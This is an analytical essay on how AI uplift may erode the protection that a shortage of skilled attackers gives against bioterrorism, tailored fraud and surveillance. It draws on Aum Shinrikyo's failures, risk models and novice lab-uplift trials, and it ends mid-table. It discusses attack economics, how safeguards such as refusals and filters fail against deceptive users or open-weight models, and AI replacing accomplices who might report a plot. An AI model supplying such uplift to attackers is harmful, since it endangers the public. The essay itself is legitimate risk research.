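# Harms held back by a shortage of skilled attackers, and what happens as AI removes it

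## Why a shortage of skilled attackers works as protection

A deliberate attack takes intent, ability, and access to the materials, tools or victim. Plenty of people have one of these, but very few have both the intent and the ability to carry out the more difficult kinds of harm, so some attacks are almost unknown. We can call this protection the skill barrier. It exists only because too few willing attackers have the know-how or skilled labour they need, and nobody built it as a defence.

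AI can supply both the skill and the labor that an attack requires. A chatbot can explain a laboratory procedure and then help when the procedure fails. A more autonomous system can probe a computer network, or read everything a stranger has posted and write them a convincing letter. Researchers call this effect uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with AI than with the internet alone. Much of the worry concerns novices, who have little or no training in the relevant field, though AI can also save experts a great deal of time. The worry extends across fields that otherwise have little in common: biological weapons, hacking, fraud, state surveillance, and the unmasking of anonymous accounts.

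The distinction between intent and capability predates the AI debate. Relman (2010), a Stanford microbiologist writing in *Nature Immunology*, treated threat as depending on intent and capability, and risk as depending on threat, vulnerability and consequence. He distrusted attempts to turn this into a formula and stressed that the terms affect one another. News of a vulnerability can prompt someone to consider an attack, for example, and a fast new way of making vaccines can deter him. Relman's "capability" includes both ability and access. Separating them is useful when discussing AI, because someone with good advice may still lack the equipment to follow it.

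A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what stands in their way, and it needs a separate line for each. It also needs some idea of the bottleneck, the step that limits how many attacks anyone can complete whatever happens to the other steps. If skill was never the bottleneck, removing the skill barrier changes little.

### Know-how, labour and willing hands

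"Too few skilled attackers" can describe three different shortages.

The most obvious barrier is a lack of know-how. Some of this knowledge is in print, and some is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and find it hard to write down, such as how to tell at a glance that a cell culture has gone wrong. A search engine helps with the printed part. One of the main things biologists and AI developers disagree about is whether an AI that answers follow-up questions can also teach the tacit part.

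Even when many people know how to carry out an attack, their time can cost too much to make it worthwhile. Any competent fraudster could research one pensioner for a day and write them a persuasive letter. But a day of the fraudster's time costs more than the letter would bring in from most pensioners, so nearly all of them get the same clumsy email as everyone else.

Even an organisation with money and expertise may lack people willing to do the work. A secret police force that wants to read a million letters needs thousands of readers, and some of them will refuse or leak what they are doing.

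### Whether able people are less willing

Even if the ability to do harm and the intent to do it were unrelated, a shortage of skill would give a good deal of protection, since few people would have both. Several writers think the protection has been stronger than that, because the people able to do the most harm are unusually unlikely to want to.

The argument starts with Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale activity. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require neither big facilities nor rare materials: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." Joy was describing the loss of the access barrier, which would leave knowledge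 as the only barrier. He did not say that knowledgeable people are less inclined to misuse what they know. He came closest in an aside about Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years, when he wrote that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

In 2008 a US commission on weapons of mass destruction located the danger among the experts themselves. Its advice, which Discover's *Bioterror Attack Likely in the Next 5 Years, Congressional Report Says* quoted, was to worry less about terrorists becoming biologists than about biologists becoming terrorists. On that view the skill barrier holds, and the trouble comes from people already on the far side of it. (The commission also thought a major biological attack somewhere in the world likely within five years. None came.)

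In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that mass destruction needs both motive and ability, and that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague is probably disciplined, with a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. A "disturbed loner" may have the motive but lacks the discipline and training. An AI system that walks a person of average ability through a long technical process, correcting mistakes over weeks or months, would give the loner a virologist's ability without a virologist's reasons for restraint. Amodei's company sells such systems, and he has made similar warnings for years, as Fortune (2026) pointed out.

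Many known terrorists are fairly well educated, which is evidence against Amodei's view. He answers that this is a selection effect. If an attack demands high ability, the people who succeed at it will have high ability, however rare malice is among able people in general. This answer is sound for attacks that require high ability. It would not explain a surplus of graduates among people who commit crude attacks, which unskilled people can also carry out, so crude attacks are the place to look for evidence that he is wrong.

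One published risk model treats people with relevant skills as more likely to attempt an attack, not less. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates how many people in a given year would set out alone to cause an epidemic. He puts the rate at about 0.3 per million among people with a laboratory doctorate in biology, 0.03 per million among science and engineering graduates, and 0.01 per million among everybody else. He reasons that biologists are more aware that the option exists, and that a person who expects a fair chance of success after three months is more likely to start than one who expects a 1% chance after a year. He also cites Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher whom the FBI suspected of the 2001 anthrax letters. These rates are largely judgement, and his ranges around them span a factor of a hundred.

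The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Amodei describes who wants to kill on a large scale. Righetti counts people who would put at least a month of work towards it, and people rarely spend a month on something they expect to fail at. Biologists could be less likely than average to want this and still be over-represented among those who start, because they have more reason to expect success. If so, AI would equip people who already intend harm and, by making success look more likely, also draw in some who had never thought it worth trying.

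In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier offers an explanation for why training and restraint go together. He writes that skill and ability were the same thing for most of history, until computers separated them. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. There may have been some bravado in the claim, but it rested on skill. The "script kiddies" who came to run other people's attack programs had ability without skill, and there were many more of them. Schneier notes that any doctor knows how to poison someone, but murderous doctors are rare because the long process of becoming a doctor also instils a moral code. People who get the ability from a tool skip that process, so they don't acquire the moral code.

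Schneier describes training as teaching restraint but gives no figures for this. A reader commenting under the essay suggested that training instead filters people out, because impulsive or malicious people have little reason to spend years studying under supervision, and teachers tend to fail students who seem dangerous. Either mechanism could produce the pattern, and probably both do. If training mainly teaches restraint, the people whom AI newly equips will be about as decent as the general public, but if it mainly filters, they will include the people whom the professions turned away.

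### An invented example

Some arithmetic shows how much protection is at stake. The numbers here are invented and describe no real population or weapon. Take a country of 100 million adults, of whom 100 are willing to carry out some terrible act and 1 in 10,000 is able to. The expected number who are both is

adults × share who are willing × share of the willing who are able.

The answer depends heavily on the last term. If the two traits are independent, willing people are as likely to be able as anyone else, and the expected number who are both is 100 × 1/10,000, or 0.01. That is one person per hundred such countries. The table shows how the answer changes with this assumption.

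| Invented assumption | Expected number both willing and able |
|---|---|
| Willingness and ability are independent | 0.01 |
| Able people are ten times less likely to be willing | about 0.001 |
| Able people are ten times more likely to be willing | about 0.1 |
| AI makes 1 adult in 10 able, regardless of willingness | 10 |

An increase from 0.01 to 10 is a factor of a thousand, and an increase from 0.001 to 10 is a factor of ten thousand. The final figure barely depends on which starting row is correct. The difference between Amodei's assumption and Righetti's therefore affects the estimate of how good the old protection was, but matters much less to where a society ends up once ability has spread equally to everyone.

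The example also shows that, as long as skilled attackers are scarce, a lack of past attacks is weak evidence about how many people are willing to attack. With 0.01 or 0.001 dangerous people in the country, we would expect decades without an attack, and those decades would be nearly as likely if 1,000 people were willing instead of 100.

The arithmetic leaves out a lot, and most of the omissions make the last row too high. Willing people give up. Righetti estimates that of those who would put a month into a biological plot, about a third would last three months and only 8% would last a year. Willing people also get caught, often because they give themselves away. In the studies Righetti collects, between about a fifth and three quarters of lone attackers revealed something about their plans. Lack of access to materials can stop even a person who knows exactly what to do. The phrase "regardless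 of willingness" also assumes that an AI developer's safeguards against misuse, such as trained refusals, filters and account bans, stop nobody.

Other omitted factors raise the figure, or at least make it unstable. Ability comes in degrees, and people can pool it. Relman thought that the experts who might be coerced or tricked into helping outnumber the people who openly intend harm. Motives also shift over time. Amodei observes that serial killing was something of a fashion among murderers in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shooting became one later, with no change in technology to explain the switch. He calls the hope that few bad actors would bother with biology the best objection to his view, but also "very flimsy protection". Current evidence does favour the sceptics. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, found little sign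 so far that generative AI significantly improves what terrorists can carry out.

Righetti's model, which includes several of the missing factors, gives a much smaller increase. He supposes that AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and that it also helps with planning. The number of people able to carry out such an attack then rises from about 89,000 to about 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, before any countermeasures. His 90% range for the 1.0% estimate is 0.15% to 13%. The chance rises about sevenfold rather than a thousandfold mainly because he thinks tens of thousands of people can already carry out such an attack, which leaves less of a barrier for AI to remove.

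### When the labour costs too much, or says no

Many people could defraud the pensioner in the earlier case, but nobody bothers, so counting capable attackers does not account for the pensioner's protection. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) explains that a convincing fraudulent message takes a person hours or days of research on the victim, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of dollars. Most targets do not pay, so only rich targets justify the expense. Everyone else receives bulk attacks, which are sent unchanged to very many people, and is spared tailored attacks, which somebody has researched and written for one victim.

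Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, put this into a deliberately simple equation for criminals who want money:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a weakness and building the attack.

The up-front cost of an attack pushes attackers to target many people, which rules out giving each one personal attention. Ransomware, which locks up a victim's files and demands payment, suits this approach because nearly everyone wants their files back, so the criminal doesn't need to know who the victim is. Attackers also neglect obscure software, because a program with 10,000 users costs less to break into than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Criminals have had to choose between tailoring attacks to a few targets and attacking many in the same way, and cheap AI labour lets them tailor attacks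 to many. The AI doesn't have to be very good, because if a tenth of the attempts fail when it makes something up, the attacker loses about a tenth of the takings.

This barrier can also disappear suddenly. As long as an hour of research costs more than it brings in, tailoring attacks to ordinary people loses money on every one of them, and once the cost drops below the return, it pays on all of them. AI helps a novice by supplying knowledge he lacks, but a capable criminal group that is short of hours may already know everything it needs and gain only because the work has become cheap. Carlini and colleagues have such a group in mind, and as of May 2025 they expected little uplift for states that could already pay for all the experts they wanted.

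Carlini also argues that conscience can limit harm when the work needs other people. In 1900 a government that wanted to follow a dissident needed a team of trained people on the street. Wiretaps let one listener cover many telephone lines, and the internet let one official track almost anyone from a desk, but a person still had to look at the material. That person might find the work creepy or wrong, and might refuse to do it or go to the press. Private plots face a similar limit, because serious harm usually takes several people with different expertise, and each recruit is another person who might call the police. An AI system that fills those roles removes the accomplices who might have reported the plot.

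It is hard to say how much people's refusal to take part has limited surveillance. Police states have generally found enough people willing to watch their neighbours, which suggests that cost limited surveillance more than conscience did. Developers train AI models to refuse harmful requests, but Carlini doubts that this will work against people who lie about their purpose, and Schneier doubts that it can work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control.

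### A defence that nobody built

The skill barrier is a by-product of how long it takes to train a virologist and how much an hour of a competent criminal's time costs. No agency maintains it, and hardly anyone tested it until researchers began giving novices AI systems and measuring what they could do. Deliberate defences, such as a lock, a spam filter or a rule that a bank must telephone before it sends a large payment, have an owner, a defined purpose and a way to be tested. When they fail, they usually leave evidence, such as a broken door or a log entry. Nobody gets a warning when the skill barrier fails, and the first sign may be an attack by someone who could not have managed it a year earlier.

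The shortage of skilled attackers also differs from a designed defence in whom it stops. It never stopped experts, but it kept their number down, and that let people leave weak systems as they were. Obscure software is less well protected than popular software, as Carlini and colleagues note, and it has survived because breaking into it was not worth a skilled person's time. Another commenter under Schneier's essay objected that a huge increase in unskilled attackers need not matter, since a defence that stops one of them stops them all. That is roughly right for a well-secured system, but the commenter also granted that where one unskilled attacker can get in, they may all get in.

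Defenders therefore have to notice the change themselves, and quickly. Shortly before Schneier wrote, the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". Their practical advice was mostly what security professionals had been recommending for decades. Many organisations could ignore that advice without harm while skilled attackers were scarce.

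## How Aum Shinrikyo failed with biological weapons

The clearest evidence that the skill barrier existed before AI comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that had money, educated recruits and a wish to kill on a large scale, but still failed with biological weapons. The group grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara, an acupuncturist, started in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties there and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Asahara had been predicting an apocalypse since 1985. At first he said that he and his followers would avert it, and later that only they would survive it. In 1990 the group spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. After that, he seems to have decided to bring the apocalypse about.

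The cult's leaders were well educated. According to a 1995 US Senate staff report, the chief scientist had a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because the cult had better research facilities than his university. The cult's "justice minister" was the youngest person ever to pass the national bar exam.

Aum attempted at least nine biological attacks, starting about five years before its Tokyo subway attack, and all of them failed, according to a 1998 New York Times investigation cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*. The targets in 1990 included two American naval bases, an airport, the parliament and the headquarters of a rival religion. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, not even the cult members who accidentally exposed themselves, and the police noticed nothing.

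The group had more success with chemical weapons. It released sarin, a nerve agent, in Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) quotes a count of 13 people killed and 6,252 injured in the subway attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives 14 dead and 50 severely injured, so most of the injured presumably had milder symptoms.

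### Why the biology failed

Japanese investigators concentrated on the chemical programme because that one had killed people. Much of what outsiders know about the biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Danzig, Sageman and Leighton. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed cult members for it, including some on death row.

Aum failed partly because it lacked the right expertise. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig said at the study's launch that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult was trying to use bacteria, but its lead biologist had trained with viruses, a difference that is easy for an outsider to miss. Another senior member was a medical doctor, so Aum's leadership included people with scientific training, but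 none of them seems to have had the relevant tacit knowledge.

The cult was also badly organised for research. About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle did the key work, and they exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please him. He could give a project money and staff at once, but the people running it were often poor judges of whether it was working. In the cult's first biological project, its own animal tests showed no effect, but it attacked anyway.

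Secrecy also hurt the programme. Keeping the work among the leaders made leaks less likely, but it deprived the programme of whatever skills other members had. The cult would not order organisms from legitimate collections, apparently because it feared that the police could trace the order. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation for the failures is that Aum never had a dangerous organism. In 1990 the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police knew nothing about any weapons, but the cult took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Danzig and colleagues call the police pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax", yet they conclude that even this occasional pressure badly disrupted the work.

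In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, compared the former Soviet and American programmes with smaller ones, including South Africa's and Aum's, and found similar problems. She argues that having the right information and experts does not guarantee a weapon, because the experts also have to work together and learn from each other. How well they do so depends on how managers organise them, and a secret programme restricts their contact with each other.

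Her 2014 book of the same title develops the argument. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of scholarly reviews of the book, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) recount how rigid planning and political interference led people in the Soviet programme to fake results, while poor coordination and repeated reorganisation held back the American one. Even so, the Soviet Union produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. Enough people and money can evidently overcome bad organisation, but Aum had far less of both than a superpower.

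Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has since argued that policymakers misjudge biological weapons because they reason from nuclear ones, where the main difficulty is getting scarce materials. For biological weapons the bigger obstacle is knowledge, as George Mason University (2024) summarises her view, and a thorough understanding of civilian biology does not easily carry over to weapons work. Bill Joy had worried about technologies that would require only knowledge, but her argument implies that acquiring the knowledge has always been the main difficulty.

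She and Danzig's team agree on the main causes, but she finds them more reassuring. She argues that the difficulties are inherent to biological weapons, so the next group should face them too. Danzig and colleagues stress that Aum kept trying through accidents and failures and eventually killed people with a different weapon. They write that such failures may be "less a source of comfort than a warning". Danzig compared the danger from cults to Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers are empty.

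### How much one group can prove

Aum's chemical and biological programmes had the same leader, money and need for secrecy, so none of these can explain on its own why only the chemistry worked. The obvious difference is that the chemists had the right training. But the cult could also buy what it needed for the chemistry on the open market, and Danzig and colleagues call the reasons for the disparity complex. Secrecy may also have harmed the biology more, because more of its know-how has to pass from person to person.

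Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, thinks several of the problems would each have been enough to stop the biological attacks. A good AI adviser would therefore have had to correct several mistakes, and Aum would have had to follow its advice. I doubt Aum would have done so, because it ignored its own animal tests.

An AI adviser would have helped more with secrecy. Aum had to choose between bringing in specialists and keeping the plot to a few people, and a capable AI system would have let it get specialist advice without recruiting anyone. The AI developer might still have noticed the questions and closed the account, so this advantage depends partly on how good the developer's safeguards are.

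Aum was also such a strange group that its failure is only a limited guide to how others would do. Its members were interested in plasma guns and in mirrors several miles wide in space, and some of them visited the archive of the inventor Nikola Tesla in Serbia to read about earthquake machines. Bleek attributes the failure about equally to Aum's bungling and to the difficulty of the task, and expects that a later group might be less inept. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, counted Aum as the only group that had tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents. Less ambitious attacks are also easier. In 1984 followers of the guru Rajneesh in Oregon, with a former nurse in charge, gave 751 people food poisoning, and nobody died.

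Asahara concluded from the failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

### The 2001 anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and to Congress, and five people died. The FBI's suspect, Bruce Ivins, was an army biodefence researcher with years of experience. His guilt remains in dispute, but if the FBI was right, one man had both the skill and the motive to carry out the attack. Aum's anthrax killed nobody, although the group had thousands of members and millions of dollars.

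The contrast supports the idea that expertise matters, but Ivins worked with anthrax for a living, so he had access as well as skill. His case doesn't show what an equally skilled person without a government laboratory would have managed. Amodei adds that neither Aum nor the sender of the letters used a contagious agent, which he thinks even they could not have done.

### Whether terrorists want as many deaths as possible

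Most terrorists are less ambitious than Aum, and many are no better organised. In *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes terrorists as mostly impulsive, ill-prepared and drawn to exotic and difficult methods. The essay cites a database of more than 19,000 attacks, of which only about 35% injured anybody.

Gwern thinks incompetence, the natural explanation, is only part of the reason, because almost all terrorist groups also pass over simple methods that would kill more people. Gwern's essay *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* argues that people join these groups mainly for company and status. It draws on the political scientist Max Abrahms, who points out that groups with identical political platforms often attack each other, and that groups tend not to disband even after a government has resolved their grievances. Gwern also notes that only 4% of 648 groups active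 between 1968 and 2006 obtained their strategic demands. I find that figure less persuasive here, since a group can kill many people and still lose politically. The neglect of simple methods is better evidence about whether terrorists want to kill as many people as possible.

Better advice would have different effects under the two explanations. If terrorists want to kill as many people as possible and fail because they don't know how, a competent adviser should make their attacks deadlier. If killing is not their main aim, they are already ignoring effective methods and would probably ignore a chatbot that suggested more. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin's finding that generative AI has made little difference so far fits the second explanation, but it would also fit if terrorists would use good advice and have not yet managed to get it.

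Gwern's view is less reassuring about biological weapons than about ordinary attacks. If a group chooses a difficult weapon because it is exciting or prestigious, the difficulty protects everyone else, and good advice reduces it. Aum looks a lot like such a group. Status-seeking may even explain some of its incompetence, since Asahara's lieutenants inflated their results to win his favour.

It is unclear how far Aum was trying to maximise deaths. It returned to biological weapons repeatedly over several years, which suggests that its apocalyptic beliefs were sincere. But Asahara ordered the subway attack only two days beforehand, after learning that a police raid was likely, and the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* suggests that he probably wanted to cause chaos and avert the raid. Danzig and colleagues think the chemical programme was more capable than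 the attack suggested. The attack's death toll is therefore a poor guide to what the cult could have done with more time.

### Ten thousand biologists a year

After Aum, several senior figures predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years (*A review of the question of WMD terrorism*, 2019), but none came.

Sceptics see this record as a problem for Amodei's claim that AI will give ability to people who have the motive, because a great many people already have the ability. Transformer points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the 2001 letters remain the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that people who have the skills don't necessarily want to use them,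 and David Manheim, who founded a research group on existential risks, said that most people are "busy".

The record of 25 quiet years is less informative than it looks about how often biologists attempt attacks, because even fairly pessimistic estimates predict few. If 10,000 people earn a laboratory doctorate in biology every year for 25 years, they accumulate roughly 3 million person-years, and at Righetti's rate for such people we would expect about one attempt. If the true rate were ten times higher, we would expect about nine attempts, and on Righetti's figures fewer than one of them would last a year.

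The objection also concerns people who already have the skill. Amodei assumes in his argument that they rarely attack, and we can infer little from this about people who want to attack but don't know how.

Amodei concedes that those people may not want to use biological weapons in particular. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and does not suit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have. It might also take months of work, and most disturbed individuals may lack the patience even with an AI system guiding them. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he does not want to rely on any of this, because one person with the motive would be enough. He adds that ideological terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, are often willing to spend a great deal of time.

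Aum's history supports him on that last point, since the group spent years on weapons that kept failing. The objection about patience is strongest for loners. But a loner has no rivals exaggerating their results and no accomplices who might talk, so AI could help with the science without also having to fix the problems of an organisation like Aum.

Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer still worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. They thought a disgruntled virology researcher with AI was more likely to succeed than an untrained person with the same help. Batalis counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which she says makes it very hard to know whether knowledge is the real barrier.

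## How much AI helps novices in the biology laboratory

Experiments can partly show whether a lack of know-how is what stops people. Researchers give beginners harmless laboratory work that resembles some of what an attacker would have to do, let half of them use AI, and compare how many in each group succeed.

### The Active Site trial

The largest experiment of this kind ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 novices. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in February 2026, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

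The AI group could use any model that Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI offered at the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group, but no laboratory training except in safety. Staff set goals but gave no instructions, so the novices had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

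Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence, which models building a virus from its genetic code. Participants had to keep human cells growing, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. Assessors judged the samples without knowing which group they came from. Hong and colleagues declared in advance that their main measure would be the share of participants who completed all three tasks.

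Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also breaks the results down by task.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
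| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

More than half of the internet-only group kept their cells growing. Hong and colleagues had expected far fewer to succeed, because sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy are standard examples of tacit knowledge. The DNA and virus tasks, however, were much harder than the experts and pilot tests had suggested.

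### Why nine completions settle so little

Only nine people finished the core sequence. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, slightly above the rate in the group without AI. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter to AI more than doubling them.

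Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a true tripling of the odds of success but only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, so it could easily have missed an effect of that size.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model that combines all five tasks and allows for differences in participants' ability. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less trust than the planned one. AI is estimated to multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical single task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate is 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped at all.

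Even at the top of that range, only about 15% of novices would have finished the sequence. The first section described a risk model by Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates to build a virus as complex as influenza. That 10-point increase is slightly more than the top of the range allows, and the trial's virus is easier to make than influenza. So the trial gives little support for an increase that large from mid-2025 models, although a determined person could work for longer than eight weeks.

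### Progress short of finishing

Counting only completed tasks doesn't distinguish someone who failed at the last step from someone who never started, so Hong and colleagues split the four main tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on every step except the last one in the DNA task.

That result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 22 steps are not independent. Anyone who gives up early also misses every later step, so one early advantage can affect the rest of the task. A model of how far people got accounts for this better, and it gives a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI helped, depending on the task.

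The cell task gives the strongest evidence that AI helped. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of the AI users succeeded, against 62.5% of the others, a statistically significant difference. Excluding people after random assignment can bias a comparison, but the two groups lost almost the same number, 13 and 12. A bigger concern is that this was one of many comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance.

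AI's help with the early steps may matter more outside the trial than inside it. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus, and most of them kept coming for eight weeks. In Righetti's risk model, most would-be attackers give up within three months. If AI mainly helps people who don't know where to begin, it could stop some would-be attackers from quitting, and a trial that pays people to stay would not measure that effect.

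The trial also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain anything. They attempted the tasks separately rather than as one project, and started some with supplied materials. Making a dangerous virus alone would therefore be considerably harder than finishing the core sequence.

### Tests on paper

Novices gain much more from AI when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on problems from eight sets of difficult biology questions and computing tasks. The team came mainly from Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the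 internet. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, typically did one long task each, with or without AI, and had up to 13 hours for the longest.

Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On four of the question sets, Zhang and colleagues could also compare them with experts who had the internet but no AI, and the novices were more accurate on three. The experts might have done better with more than the 15 to 30 minutes they had per question, but the result is still remarkable for people with little or no training in biology.

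The AI models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, which suggests that some participants overruled correct answers. The models' higher scores also make the fourfold gain harder to interpret, because a novice who copies a model's answer gets the model's score without learning anything. A written test of this kind therefore partly measures how good the model is.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar gain. Non-experts with AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus than those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute tested the plans' feasibility in a real laboratory, which is a stricter check than asking an expert to judge them. Its internal studies also found that novices with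 AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Their success alone does not show how much AI helped, though, since many of Active Site's novices grew cells without any AI.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that AI models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory plans and troubleshooting. It also found that the models still struggled to design a DNA construct from start to finish, as EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) noted. DNA assembly was also the one task on which Active Site's AI group fell behind. The institute warned against assuming that a model which does well in a controlled test will be as useful in practice.

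### Why good answers did not become finished work

Hong and colleagues suggest that test questions make AI look more capable than it is because experts write them. An expert uses the right terms and includes the details that matter. A novice in the laboratory may not know which details matter, and often cannot tell when an answer is wrong or work out what to ask next.

The participants' behaviour fits this explanation. The AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded a picture, even though a photograph could have shown the model what had gone wrong. The heaviest users were no more successful at growing cells than the rest. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if people learn manual skills best by watching others. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users lost some confidence in AI, while the internet-only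 group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees at Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure with bacteria. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The researchers switched to a text-based model, OpenAI's o1, for the pilot. It mostly avoided that mistake, but users said its long answers slowed them down.

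Three of the five people with AI finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Even if AI made no difference, groups this small would show a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Staff helped anyone who got stuck. After second attempts, four people with AI had finished. The paper reports three finishers in the group without AI, but the attempts it describes add up to two. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the results consistent with uplift. They argue that future studies should concentrate on how AI helps or hinders people, because a convincing statistical test would need far more participants.

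Errors also compound over a long procedure. Someone with a 90% chance of getting each step right, and no second tries, would complete a ten-step procedure about 35% of the time, whereas the same accuracy on a test would earn a score of 90%. Halving the error rate at each step would raise the completion rate to about 60%. These numbers are hypothetical, and Active Site's participants could try again, but the example shows how a fairly small improvement in advice could produce a large improvement in completed work.

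In an essay for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, Righetti points out that a trial measures both what the model can do and how well people use it. People with more practice, or with software that makes the model easier to use in a laboratory, might get more from the same model. He still thinks the trial should lower most experts' estimates of the current risk, because many of them had relied on test scores.

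### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Some people took the low completion rates as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects us, and others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough yet. The data help decide between these readings because the DNA task began with a planning step that needed no manual skill. Participants had to work out which materials to combine and by what method.

In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 participants with AI who requested materials passed this step because they had asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so the problem seemed to be in the laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then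 used the wrong ones.

| People in the AI group | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials for the DNA task | 60 | 60 |
| Had a plan that could have worked | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Completed it, as a share of those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

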